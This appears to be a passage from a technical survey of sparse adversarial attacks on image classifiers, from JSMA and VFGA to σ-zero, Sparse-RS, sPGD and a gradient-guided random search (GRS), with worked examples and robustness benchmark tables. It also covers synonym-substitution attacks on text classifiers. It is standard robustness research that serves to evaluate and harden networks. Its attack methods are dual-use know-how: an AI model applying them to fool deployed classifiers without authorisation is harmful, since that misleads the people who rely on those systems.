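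The computation this version needs grows with the square of the number of features. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, a CIFAR-10 image has 4.7 million pairs of colour values, and an ImageNet image has 11 billion. Modas and colleagues left JSMA out of their ImageNet tests for this reason.

### VFGA step by step

The Voting Folded Gaussian Attack (VFGA) chooses one feature at a time but tries several sizes of change. Césaire, Schott and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks*. The untargeted version repeats these steps:

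1. Compute the gradient of the true class's probability at the current image.
2. For every feature not yet changed, multiply the gradient by the remaining room, which is the distance to 1 for an increase and to 0 for a decrease. Select the feature whose increase promises the largest drop in probability, and the feature whose decrease does.
3. Draw ten sizes of change for each of the two features. Each size is the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution whose standard deviation equals the room. About a third of the draws exceed the room, and the attack clips these to the limit.
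4. Run the classifier on all 20 candidate images and keep the one with the lowest probability for the true class.
5. Rule out any further change to that feature. Stop if the label has changed or no features are left, and otherwise go back to step 1.

Trying several sizes helps against the bent classifier on which FGSM failed. Its first feature has a weight of 4 above 0.4 and −4 below. All four features start at 0.5, and the margin is 1.2. The first feature has the largest product of gradient and room, but moving it all the way to 0 raises the margin to 2.4. Moving the other three to 0 then lowers the margin only to 0.4, so an attack that always makes full-size changes fails even after changing every feature.

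VFGA also selects the first feature, but any decrease of less than 0.2 lowers the margin. About 31% of draws are that small, so there is a 98% chance that at least one of the ten draws is. Suppose the best draw is 0.12, which lowers the margin to 0.88. In the second round, the second feature has the largest product, and a clipped draw moves it to 0. This lowers the margin to −0.12, so the attack succeeds with two changes.

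Césaire and colleagues show the same failure on an ImageNet network. On one image, a version of JSMA that changed one feature at a time ran for more than 3,000 iterations without affecting the class probabilities. VFGA reached the target label in fewer than 400.

Letting the attack both increase and decrease colour values matters more than the number of draws. On a CIFAR-10 network, the full attack changed a median of 11 colour values, compared with 20 for a version that could only increase them. Doubling the draws from ten to 20 left the median at 11 and reduced the mean only from 17.0 to 16.8. More draws do help when the attack has to reach a particular class. In targeted attacks on the same network, using 100 draws instead of ten reduced the median from 174 to 105 and the mean from 641 to 154.

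The published figure for VFGA's computation is probably too low. Césaire and colleagues report an average of 99 "model propagations" per image on that network, but 17 rounds with 20 candidates each would take 340 forward passes. Their count apparently does not include every image in a batch.

### Following an order fixed at the start

JSMA and VFGA compute a new ranking after every change. GreedyPixel, by Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), ranks the pixels once and then goes through them in that order. It is mainly a black-box attack, so it computes the ranking from the gradients of a substitute, or surrogate, model.

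At each pixel, the attack tries raising or lowering each of the three colour values by the full ε, which gives eight combinations. It keeps the combination that lowers the margin most, or leaves the pixel unchanged if none lowers it. Covering a whole CIFAR-10 image this way takes 8,192 queries, whereas testing every combination for all the pixels together would take 2³⁰⁷² queries.

With ε = 4/255 and at most 20,000 queries per image, GreedyPixel succeeded on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images tested. It used an average of 1,997 queries, enough to try about 250 pixels. On ImageNet, 20,000 queries are enough to try only 2,500 of an image's 50,176 pixels, and the success rate against a standard network was 60.0%. It rose to 98.1% with 100,000 queries.

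The surrogate's ranking contributed little to the ImageNet result, since a random order achieved 54.9%. Ranking the pixels by the attacked network's gradients achieved 86.1%, so a better ranking can make a large difference.

Updating the ranking more often made GreedyPixel less successful. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 100% to 91.6% when it computed a new ranking every 300 pixels, and to 40.0% when it did so every 100. GreedyPixel returns to the top of the list after each update, so it probably uses most of its queries on pixels it has already tried. JSMA and VFGA avoid this problem because they exclude features that they can no longer usefully change.

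After one full pass of GreedyPixel, changing a single pixel may still lower the margin, because the best values for an early pixel may depend on later changes. Wang and colleagues write that no such change can lower it further at that point, but this is only guaranteed after a full pass that changes nothing. GreedyPixel can revise earlier choices on a second pass, but an attack on ImageNet with 20,000 queries never reaches a second pass.

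### Growing the set and then pruning it

A search that only adds pixels can end up with changes it no longer needs. Suppose the margin is 1.2. Changing pixel A alone lowers it by 0.6, and changing B or C alone lowers it by 0.5. A's effect adds to that of B or C, but changing B and C together lowers the margin by 1.3. A greedy search changes A first because it has the largest effect, then B, which leaves a margin of 0.1, and finally C. It changes three pixels, although B and C would have been enough.

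GreedyFool, by Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020), adds a second stage to remove such pixels. In the first stage, it repeatedly computes the gradient of the margin, adds the pixels with the largest gradients to its set, and updates every pixel in the set. It also favors pixels where a change would be hard to see. Unlike VFGA, it can therefore keep adjusting pixels it chose early on.

The second stage begins once the label has changed:

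1. Set the smallest remaining change to zero.
2. Rescale the other changes to each size from one brightness level up to the budget, and test the results.
3. If any of these images still has the wrong label, keep the one with the smallest changes. If none does, restore the pixel and mark it as necessary.
4. Repeat until every remaining pixel is necessary.

In the example, removing B or C brings back the correct label but removing A does not, so the attack drops A and ends with the smallest set. Pruning can only find sets contained in the one built in the first stage, so it won't find the best set if that set includes any pixel the first stage didn't choose.

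Dong and colleagues measured the effect of pruning on ImageNet with changes of up to ten brightness levels. Without the visibility guidance, pruning reduced the mean number of changed pixels from 537 to 427 and the median from 188 to 161. The size of each change had a larger effect: making every change in the first stage equally large, instead of proportional to its gradient, raised the mean from 537 to 1,149. By contrast, dense attacks lose little by using only the sign of the gradient because they spread the change over many values.

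### Solving a linear version of the problem

The smallest set of features to change is easy to find for a linear classifier, so SparseFool approximates the decision boundary with a plane. It runs DeepFool to find a nearby point on the boundary and uses the gradient there to define the plane. It then changes the feature with the largest weight to move the image towards the plane. If that feature reaches 0 or 1 before the image reaches the plane, the attack leaves it there and changes the feature with the next largest weight.

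Suppose the starting margin on the linear classifier with weights (4, 2, 1, 1) were 2.4. Changing only the first feature, the attack would have to lower it by 0.6 to bring the margin to 0, but the feature starts at 0.5 and can't go below 0. Setting it to 0 leaves a margin of 0.4, and lowering the second feature by 0.2 brings that to 0.

The search has to keep pixel values within the valid range. Modas and colleagues also tried an ℓ1 version of DeepFool that ignored this limit. It changed only 0.037% of the pixels in ImageNet images and succeeded almost every time, but after clipping to the valid range, only 13% of the images still had the wrong label.

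SparseFool orders its changes to minimise their total size, which does not always minimise their number. It changes a feature with a large weight first, even if that feature is already close to its limit and can contribute almost nothing. VFGA multiplies each feature's gradient by how far the feature can still move, so it would skip this one.

Because the true boundary is curved, reaching the plane that approximates it may not change the label. If the label stays the same, SparseFool repeats the procedure from the new point. It can also aim past the boundary by a factor λ. Values of λ near 1 produce sparser perturbations but more failures and repetitions. Modas and colleagues used 1 for MNIST and 3 for CIFAR-10.

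In the SparseFool paper's tests on one CIFAR-10 network, SparseFool changed a median of 1.07% of pixels in 0.34 seconds, compared with 2.25% in 6.28 seconds for JSMA. JSMA had the harder task because it had to reach a randomly chosen class, while SparseFool could go to the nearest one. On another CIFAR-10 network, Dong and colleagues found that both attacks changed a median of 13 pixels, while GreedyFool changed four.

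Even SparseFool can change far more pixels than necessary. On one network, it changed 1.07% of pixels (about 11), while an evolutionary search without gradients changed only 0.15% (one or two). That search took about 300 times as long, and Modas and colleagues ran it on only 100 images.

Césaire and colleagues compared several of these attacks and the Brendel–Bethge attack, which follows the decision boundary, on 6,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the number of changed colour values.

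| Attack | Inception-v3, median | Inception-v3, mean | VGG-16, median | VGG-16, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brendel–Bethge | 37 | 44 | 25 | 39 |
| GreedyFool | 79 | 86 | 31 | 66 |
| VFGA | 64 | 198 | 43 | 78 |
| SparseFool | 167.5 | 348 | 164 | 216 |

GreedyFool's median of 79 changed values on Inception-v3 is close to the 27 pixels (81 values) that Dong and colleagues reported for the same type of network. VFGA's median there was lower than GreedyFool's, but its mean was more than twice as high. It therefore did well on the typical image and very badly on some others, as expected of a search that cannot undo its early choices.

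### Pruning from a change to the whole image

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack works in the opposite direction from JSMA. It starts by allowing every pixel to change and runs their ℓ2 attack to find an adversarial example. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of the loss to estimate how much that change contributed. It resets the least useful pixels to their original values, freezes them, and runs the ℓ2 attack again on the rest. It repeats these steps until the ℓ2 attack fails, then returns the last adversarial example it found.

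In each round, the attack can assign new values to all the pixels that are still free, so these can make up for the frozen ones. But a frozen pixel stays frozen, so a poor early decision is as permanent as in JSMA.

Carlini and Wagner describe the final set as "minimal (but possibly not minimum)", meaning that no pixel can be removed from it, although a different, smaller set may exist. The set may not even be minimal, because the attack stops at the first failure without testing whether it could have frozen a different pixel instead. GreedyFool's second stage does test each remaining pixel.

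Running a full ℓ2 attack in every round would be slow, so each round can start from the previous solution, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls a warm start. Carlini and Wagner's optimisations made the attack about as fast as a single ℓ2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it remained much slower on ImageNet.

The attack in *AutoAdversary* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) chooses pixels while it optimises the perturbation, rather than in separate rounds of attacking and freezing. It trains a second network that turns the current perturbation into a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each colour value, then multiplies the perturbation by the mask. The loss includes the average of the mask, so training keeps a change only if it helps the attack enough to offset what it adds to the loss. During the run, an increasingly steep function pushes the mask's numbers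 towards 0 or 1. If the function starts too steep, the mask settles before training can influence it, and the choice of pixels is effectively random. The mask network has 9.4 million weights for CIFAR-10 and 31 million for ImageNet, and the attack trains it from scratch for every image.

### σ-zero

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed values with a smooth function that has a useful gradient:

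Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ).

Each term is 0 for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a large change. With σ = 0.001, the standard setting, a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, a change of 0.03 as 0.47 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. For the linear classifier, the terms sum to 3.83 for the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation, which changes all four features by 0.15, and to 0.99 for the smallest ℓ1 perturbation, which changes one feature by 0.3.

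This function is steepest for changes of about 0.02 and nearly flat for large ones. Minimising it therefore pushes small changes towards zero and has little effect on large ones, whereas an ℓ1 penalty pushes all changes towards zero equally.

σ-zero minimises the margin plus the smooth count divided by the number of features. Once the label is wrong, it treats the margin as zero, so only the count matters. The attack therefore switches between finding an adversarial example and making it sparser, without a weight like Carlini and Wagner's c. Each iteration works as follows:

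1. Compute the gradient of this loss and scale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Take a step of size η against the gradient, and clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero.
4. Reduce η along a cosine curve.
5. Raise τ by 0.01η if the image is adversarial, and lower it by the same amount if it isn't.
6. Save the perturbation if it is adversarial and changes fewer values than the best one so far.

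The step size starts at 1 and the threshold at 0.3. Cinà and colleagues used these settings for all their networks and ran 1,000 iterations, or about 2,000 passes per image.

On the linear classifier, the attack finds the smallest set in three iterations:

| Iteration | Threshold | Perturbation δ | Values changed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | (−0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) | 2 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 0.31 | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 2 | 4.2 |
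| 3 | 0.30 | (−0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | −0.8 |

The first step changes all four features, but the changes to the last two are only 0.25, so the threshold removes them. In the second step the label is already wrong, so the attack moves the two remaining changes toward zero, but the step is so large that they overshoot and the label becomes correct again. The third step follows the margin, moving the first feature down by 1 and the second by about 0.5. This returns the second feature almost to its original value, and the threshold removes the small remaining change. Unlike VFGA, σ-zero can drop a feature at any time and bring it back later.

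An ablation study, which removes parts of the attack to see what they contribute, gives the median number of changed values on two CIFAR-10 networks:

| Version of σ-zero | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 32 | 20 |
| Fixed threshold | 32 | 21 |
| No gradient scaling | 65 | 46 |
| Fixed threshold and no gradient scaling | 505 | 144 |
| No threshold | 3,070 | 3,068 |

Without a threshold, the attack changes nearly all 3,072 values, because the smooth count makes changes small without making them exactly zero. Adjusting the threshold makes almost no difference as long as the attack scales its gradients, although Cinà and colleagues conclude that every component is essential. They also didn't test the attack without the smooth count, so their results don't show how much it contributes.

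The attack isn't sensitive to its settings. On one CIFAR-10 network, Cinà and colleagues varied σ from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1 and the initial threshold from 0 to 0.5, and the median number of changed values stayed between 12 and 14.

They then compared σ-zero with other attacks that look for the smallest perturbation. The medians below include images that the network misclassified before any attack. These images count as needing no changes, so the medians are lower than they would be for correctly classified images alone.

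| Attack | CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 | ImageNet, standard training | ImageNet, trained against ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 11 | 32 | 5 | 23 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 16 | 34 | 7 | 31 |
| VFGA | 24 | 51 | 14 | 66 |
| FMN | 26 | 52 | 12 | 58 |
| EAD | 90 | 800 | 460 | 572 |
| SparseFool | 3,072 | 3,072 | – | – |

The Brendel–Bethge attack came closest to σ-zero but took 232 seconds per image on the standard ImageNet network, compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero. VFGA was fast on CIFAR-10 but needed more than 40 GB of graphics memory on ImageNet, where σ-zero used at most 3.2 GB in these tests. EAD's high counts show that a small ℓ1 norm does not guarantee few changes.

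SparseFool's result is harder to explain. Modas and colleagues had found that adversarial training raised the share of pixels SparseFool changed only from 1.27% to 2.44%, but in Cinà and colleagues' comparison it typically changed every value. The two studies used different networks, and their code or settings may also have differed. The comparison also leaves out GreedyFool and Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack, so it does not establish how σ-zero compares with the other attacks that prune. Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero usually beats attacks with a fixed limit on the number of changes.

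### Replacing words one at a time

Attacks on text classifiers often grow a set of changed words in the same way. A typical attack deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much their deletion lowers the true class's score. It then works down this ranking, which stays fixed as in GreedyPixel, and tries several substitutes for each word, usually synonyms to preserve the meaning. It keeps the substitute that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word until the label flips.

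A 20-word review with ten possible substitutes for each word has 11²⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰. Ranking the words takes 20 evaluations, and replacing three of them takes another 30. A greedy search without a ranking tries every substitute for every unchanged word at each step, so three replacements take 200 + 190 + 180 = 570 evaluations. Beam search keeps several partly altered texts at each step instead of only the best one, so a weak first choice does less harm. With four texts kept at each step, three replacements take up to 1,680 evaluations. A genetic search keeps a population of altered texts, combines pairs of them and makes further random replacements.

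Yoo and colleagues compared these methods in *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), using the same permitted substitutes for every search. Earlier papers had often introduced a new search together with a new set of substitutes, so it was unclear which had raised the success rate. Yoo and colleagues recommended the ranked greedy search for long texts or when time is short, and otherwise beam search or particle swarm optimisation, which moves a population of altered texts towards the best ones found so far.

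## Searching with a fixed limit on the number of pixels

If the number of pixels k is fixed in advance, an attack can change all k from the start and use the whole search to improve its choice of pixels and colours. The main attacks of this kind differ in how they use the gradient and in whether they ever reject a change.

### The one-pixel attack

The smallest limit is a single pixel. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched for that pixel with differential evolution, a method that improves a population of candidates without gradients. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The attack starts with 400 random candidates. In every generation it makes 400 new ones, each by taking one candidate and adding half the difference between two others. If the three have column numbers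 10, 20 and 14, the new one has column number 13. A new candidate replaces its predecessor only if it scores better. The attack runs for up to 100 generations.

Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack changed the label of 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of correctly classified images on three CIFAR-10 networks. Their better-known figures, from 63.5% to 72.9%, come from a version of the test set distributed by the contest site Kaggle, in which some images are already blurred, rotated or otherwise altered. Those figures also include images that the networks had misclassified before the attack. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 16% of the 150 images tested.

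The search used an average of 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations on the Kaggle images. Trying every pixel of a 32×32 image in all eight extreme colours, those with each channel at 0 or 1, takes only 1,024 × 8 = 8,192. CornerSearch, a black-box attack from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019), starts by doing this. It then ranks the one-pixel changes and tries random combinations of the best ones, using more pixels until the label flips. On a CIFAR-10 network, it changed a median of two pixels. On a 224×224 image, however, the first stage alone takes more than 400,000 evaluations.

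### PGD₀

In the same paper, Croce and Hein adapted projected gradient descent to a pixel limit. Their attack, PGD₀, takes a gradient step that changes the whole image, then projects the result back within the limit by restoring all but k pixels to their original values.

The projection keeps the pixels whose changes, after clipping to the valid range, most reduce the squared distance to the image the gradient step produced. Suppose the valid range is 0 to 1, and a step raises one greyscale pixel from 0.9 to 1.9 and another from 0.5 to 1.0. Clipping cuts the first change from 1.0 to 0.1, so keeping it reduces the squared distance by 1.0² − 0.9² = 0.19. Keeping the second change reduces it by 0.5² = 0.25. The projection therefore ranks the second pixel higher, although the gradient step moved it only half as far.

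PGD₀ is fast, and it was the strongest attack Croce and Hein tested on an MNIST network for limits of four pixels or more. It did worse on larger images. With a limit of 100 pixels on a simplified version of ImageNet, it succeeded on 39.3% of images, while CornerSearch succeeded on 64.0%. One likely reason is that PGD₀ tends to get stuck on one set of pixels. A pixel in the set keeps the change it has built up over many steps, and a pixel outside the set can replace it only by gaining a larger change in a single step.

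### Sparse-RS

Random search avoids projection altogether, because it only ever builds candidates that respect the limit. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, developed an attack that needs nothing but the classifier's scores:

1. Choose k pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Restore some of these pixels to their original values, and replace them with the same number of randomly chosen new pixels in random extreme colours.
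3. Evaluate the new image. Keep the swap if the loss has fallen, and otherwise return to the previous image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the label changes or the query budget runs out, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on.

With k = 20 and an initial swap of 80%, the attack starts by replacing 16 pixels at a time and ends by replacing one. Large swaps let the attack explore quickly while the current set is no better than a random one. Once most of the set is useful, a large swap would nearly always remove more good pixels than it adds.

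Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS on two standard ImageNet networks with limits of 50 pixels and 10,000 queries. The error rates under attack, which include images the networks misclassified from the start, were 98.2% and 95.8%, compared with 87.0% and 81.2% for PGD₀ with full access to the gradients. With a limit of 50 colour values instead of 50 pixels, the Sparse-RS error rates fell to 92.8% and 88.8%. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS changed the label of every image that one of the networks had classified correctly, using a median of 25 queries.

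Sparse-RS also works where gradients are impractical to compute. One MNIST classifier runs an optimisation for every prediction, so earlier tests had relied on black-box attacks. With a limit of 12 pixels, the strongest of these had produced an error rate of 31%, while Sparse-RS produced 55%.

### Sparse-PGD

Sparse-RS does not use the gradient even when it is available. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) presents a gradient-based attack, sPGD, which splits the perturbation into new values for every pixel and a mask that selects k of those pixels. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so sPGD gives each pixel a continuous score and selects the k pixels with the highest scores.

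Each iteration updates both the values and the scores. The values move by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, as in ℓ∞ attacks, because the only limit on them is the valid range. The scores move by an ordinary gradient step of fixed length. Suppose k = 2 and four pixels have scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, so the mask selects the first two. Raising the third score to 0.35 doesn't change the mask, but raising it to 0.45 makes the third pixel replace the second.

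The search can stall because small changes in the scores often don't change the mask. If the mask has stayed the same for three iterations and the classifier still predicts the correct label, sPGD draws new random scores for all the pixels and continues with the values it has already computed.

The attack has two versions, which differ in which pixels they update. The projected version updates only the k pixels in the mask, since the others have no effect on the current image. The unprojected version updates every pixel, so that a pixel already has a promising colour when it enters the mask. Zhong and Liu found that the projected version is better at refining a given set of pixels and the unprojected version is better at exploring new ones.

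### Sparse-AutoAttack

Zhong and Liu combined both versions of sPGD with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. It runs the unprojected version, then the projected one, then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 iterations, and passes only the images that are still classified correctly to the next attack. They left out the shrinking step sizes, momentum and DLR loss of the original AutoAttack because none of these helped under a pixel limit.

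The ensemble needs both kinds of attack because neither is reliable on every network. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with k = 20.

| Network trained against | Sparse-RS | sPGD, projected | sPGD, unprojected | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks | 8.5 | 9.1 | 14.6 | 6.7 |
| ℓ2 attacks | 10.5 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| ℓ1 attacks | 25.0 | 17.9 | 18.8 | 16.9 |
| PGD₀ | 2.9 | 9.9 | 21.6 | 2.4 |
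| sPGD (sAT) | 36.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 36.2 |

The gradient attacks are stronger on the networks trained against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and Sparse-RS is stronger on the other three. In the last row the gap is almost 40 points, so a test with sPGD alone would make the network look twice as robust as it is. Zhong and Liu attribute such gaps to gradient masking.

### Networks trained against sparse attacks

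The last network in the table, sAT, comes from adversarial training with 20 steps of sPGD per batch. A variant called sTRADES uses a loss that balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. Sparse-RS doesn't suit this kind of training because it achieves very little in 20 steps. Zhong and Liu trained both networks with a limit of 120 pixels, six times the limit they later used in testing, and chose one version of sPGD at random for each batch.

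With a limit of 20 pixels, the ensemble reduced the accuracy of sTRADES to 61.7%, compared with 16.9% for the best network trained against ℓ1 attacks. Training with PGD₀ gave almost no protection. Zhong and Liu retrained networks with PGD₀, and the ensemble reduced the networks' accuracy to between 2.4% and 4.5% at the same limit. Croce and Hein had reported 46.0% accuracy for a network trained with PGD₀ under their strongest attack, but their test allowed only ten pixels and used weaker attacks.

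Training with a single step of sPGD would be much faster, but the resulting networks are far less robust. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, found that one-step training reduced sAT's robust accuracy from 36.2% to 0.0% and sTRADES's from 61.7% to 31.0%. FGSM training can cause the same catastrophic overfitting, but for a different reason. Networks trained with FGSM often fail against smaller versions of the perturbations they trained on. But when Zhong and colleagues scaled down the one-step sparse perturbations, a one-step network still classified at least 69% of the images correctly. The ensemble reduced the same network's accuracy to zero, so they concluded that the one-step attack had mainly been choosing the wrong pixels.

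Three additions fixed the problem: soft labels (which assign some probability to other classes), a loss that includes the unaltered images, and random noise in the training data. The resulting network reached 63.0% robust accuracy after 50 minutes of training, while the 20-step sTRADES network took five and a half hours to reach 61.7%. The faster method lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89.8% to 82.5%. It also nearly closed the gap between the two kinds of attack, with 65.4% accuracy under Sparse-RS and 67.2% under the stronger version of sPGD. This suggests that much of sAT's apparent resistance to sPGD came from misleading gradients.

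### Proposing a move and accepting it

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) examines whether one attack could replace the ensemble. It describes every attack with a pixel limit as a local search that repeatedly proposes a change to the current set of pixels and their colours, then accepts or rejects it according to a rule. Sparse-RS proposes random swaps and accepts only those that lower the loss. sPGD proposes changes based on the gradient and accepts all of them, even if the loss gets worse.

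Accepting everything is risky because gradients describe small changes, and changing a pixel to any colour is a large one. Let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to one pixel's C colour values, and v the change to that pixel. The gradient predicts that the margin will change by g·v. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance as the pixel's colour changes, the true change in the margin, Δm, satisfies

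|Δm − g·v| ≤ λ‖v‖₂²/2 ≤ λC/2.

The second inequality holds because no colour value can change by more than 1. For a colour image, C is 3, so the error can be as large as 1.5λ. Suppose the gradient predicts that a change will lower the margin by 0.4. If λ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.3, so the margin must fall. If λ is 0.4, the error can reach 0.6, and the margin could rise by as much as 0.2.

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most about 1/32 of the full range available when only the number of pixels is limited. The effect predicted from the gradient is then 32 times smaller, but the bound on the prediction's error is about 1,000 times smaller because it grows with the square of the change. Following the gradient at every step therefore works much better for small changes to many pixels than for large changes to a few.

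### How much rejecting bad moves helps

The paper uses a simplified image of 1,024 pixels to show the value of rejecting bad moves. Fifty of the pixels are helpful, meaning that changing any one of them lowers the margin by the same amount, but the gradient gives no information about which ones they are. The attack may change 20 pixels and succeeds once ten of those are helpful.

An attack that accepts every proposal is then just testing one uninformed set after another. The chance that a given set contains at least ten helpful pixels is at most

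C(20, 10) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸,

where C(20, 10) = 184,756 is the number of ways to choose ten pixels from 20. This is about one success in 70 million steps.

Greedy acceptance, which keeps a swap only if the margin falls, lets the attack accumulate helpful pixels one at a time. If the set already contains j of them, a random single-pixel swap improves it with probability

(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004.

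The first factor is the chance of removing an unhelpful pixel, and the second is the chance of adding a helpful one. Finding the first helpful pixel takes an average of 20 steps, and finding the tenth takes about 45. Finding all ten takes about 300 steps.

Croce and colleagues had derived an equivalent formula for Sparse-RS on a linear classifier when every changed feature must be among the most useful ones. With the numbers above, making all 20 pixels helpful would take about 2,070 steps, including 650 for the last pixel. Random search therefore slows down sharply when nearly every changed pixel must be helpful, and this is when a good gradient could save the most time.

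The assumption that effects add up is reasonable for small moves, although real images are not this simple. On the networks tested, the separate effects of adding one pixel and removing another predicted the effect of doing both, with correlations from 0.95 to 1.00.

### Five rules for using the gradient

To find out what the gradient is good for, the paper stopped trial searches partway and compared the gradient's predictions with the true effect of each possible change. It did this on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks, using images that it did not use in the final tests. The measurements led to five rules:

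1. Accept a move only if the true loss improves. Predicted and true changes in the margin from adding a pixel had correlations of only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks. On sAT and sTRADES the correlations were negative.
2. Follow the gradient loosely when choosing pixels to add. On two robust ImageNet networks, the gradient predicted that the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but adding one of them actually raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.
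3. Follow the gradient more closely when choosing pixels to remove. On the robust ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for removing a pixel, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for adding one.
4. Use the gradient's sign to choose a new pixel's colour, and don't spend further steps adjusting it. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, this gave the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a random choice.
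5. Don't propose the same pixel again until the attack has accepted a move. Until then the gradient stays the same, so the attack would keep returning to the same few highly ranked pixels.

The temperature, T, controls how closely the attack follows a ranking. The attack draws each pixel with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the pixel's score exceeds the average. A pixel four standard deviations above average is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one at T = 4, and about 55 times as likely at T = 1. A very high temperature makes all pixels about equally likely to be drawn, as in Sparse-RS, and a temperature near zero almost always picks the top pixel.

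The paper sets the temperature T to 4 for adding pixels and 1 for removing them. Lowering it to 1 for additions weakened the attack on the two ImageNet networks used for tuning, raising robust accuracy from 7.4% to 13.0% on one and from 7.8% to 11.0% on the other.

### GRS step by step

The attack that follows these rules is called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS):

1. Choose k random pixels, give them random colours, and compute the margin and gradient.
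2. Set the number of pixels to swap, q, which starts at 80% of k and falls to one on the same schedule as in Sparse-RS.
3. For each unchanged pixel, calculate how much the gradient predicts that changing it to its best colour would lower the margin. For each changed pixel, calculate how much its present change contributes.
4. Draw q pixels to add, favouring large predicted reductions, and q pixels to remove, favouring small contributions. Exclude any pixel proposed since the last accepted move. If either group has fewer than q pixels left, clear the list of exclusions.
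5. Make the swap, give the new pixels their best colours, and compute the new margin and gradient.
6. If the margin has fallen, keep the new image and clear the list of exclusions. Otherwise return to the previous image and its gradient.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the steps run out.

The signs of the gradient determine the best colour in step 3. Suppose a pixel's red, green and blue values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the margin's gradient with respect to them is (−0.6, 0.4, −0.1). Raising red, lowering green and raising blue each reduce the margin, so the best colour is (1, 0, 1). The predicted reduction is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.69.

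While the margin is 0.5 or more, GRS takes the gradient from the cross-entropy instead. The acceptance test always uses the margin.

### GRS against the ensemble

The main comparison covers 18 settings: 13 on CIFAR-10, from 12 networks, and one for each of five ImageNet networks. Every attack ran for 10,000 steps on 1,000 or 2,000 images that were not used to tune it. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The sPGD column shows the stronger of its two versions, and the last column shows the stronger attack where the difference was statistically significant. XCiT is a type of transformer, and the other networks are convolutional.

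| Network and training | k | sPGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 | – |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, PreAct ResNet-18 | 20 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 | GRS |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ResNet-18 | 20 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 5.0 | GRS |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, first WideResNet | 20 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 3.4 | GRS |
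| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, second WideResNet | 20 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.1 | GRS |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, XCiT | 20 | 9.7 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 8.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, PreAct ResNet-18 | 20 | 8.5 | 13.3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ResNet-18 | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 | Ensemble |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, first WideResNet | 20 | 10.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 | GRS |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, second WideResNet | 20 | 15.4 | 18.2 | 13.7 | 11.8 | GRS |
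| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 | – |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 | GRS |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ResNet-18 | 50 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, first ResNet-50 | 50 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, second ResNet-50 | 50 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, XCiT | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | GRS |

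In 17 of the 18 settings, GRS was either stronger than the ensemble or within one point of it, and it matched or beat the ensemble's best single member. It was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight settings.

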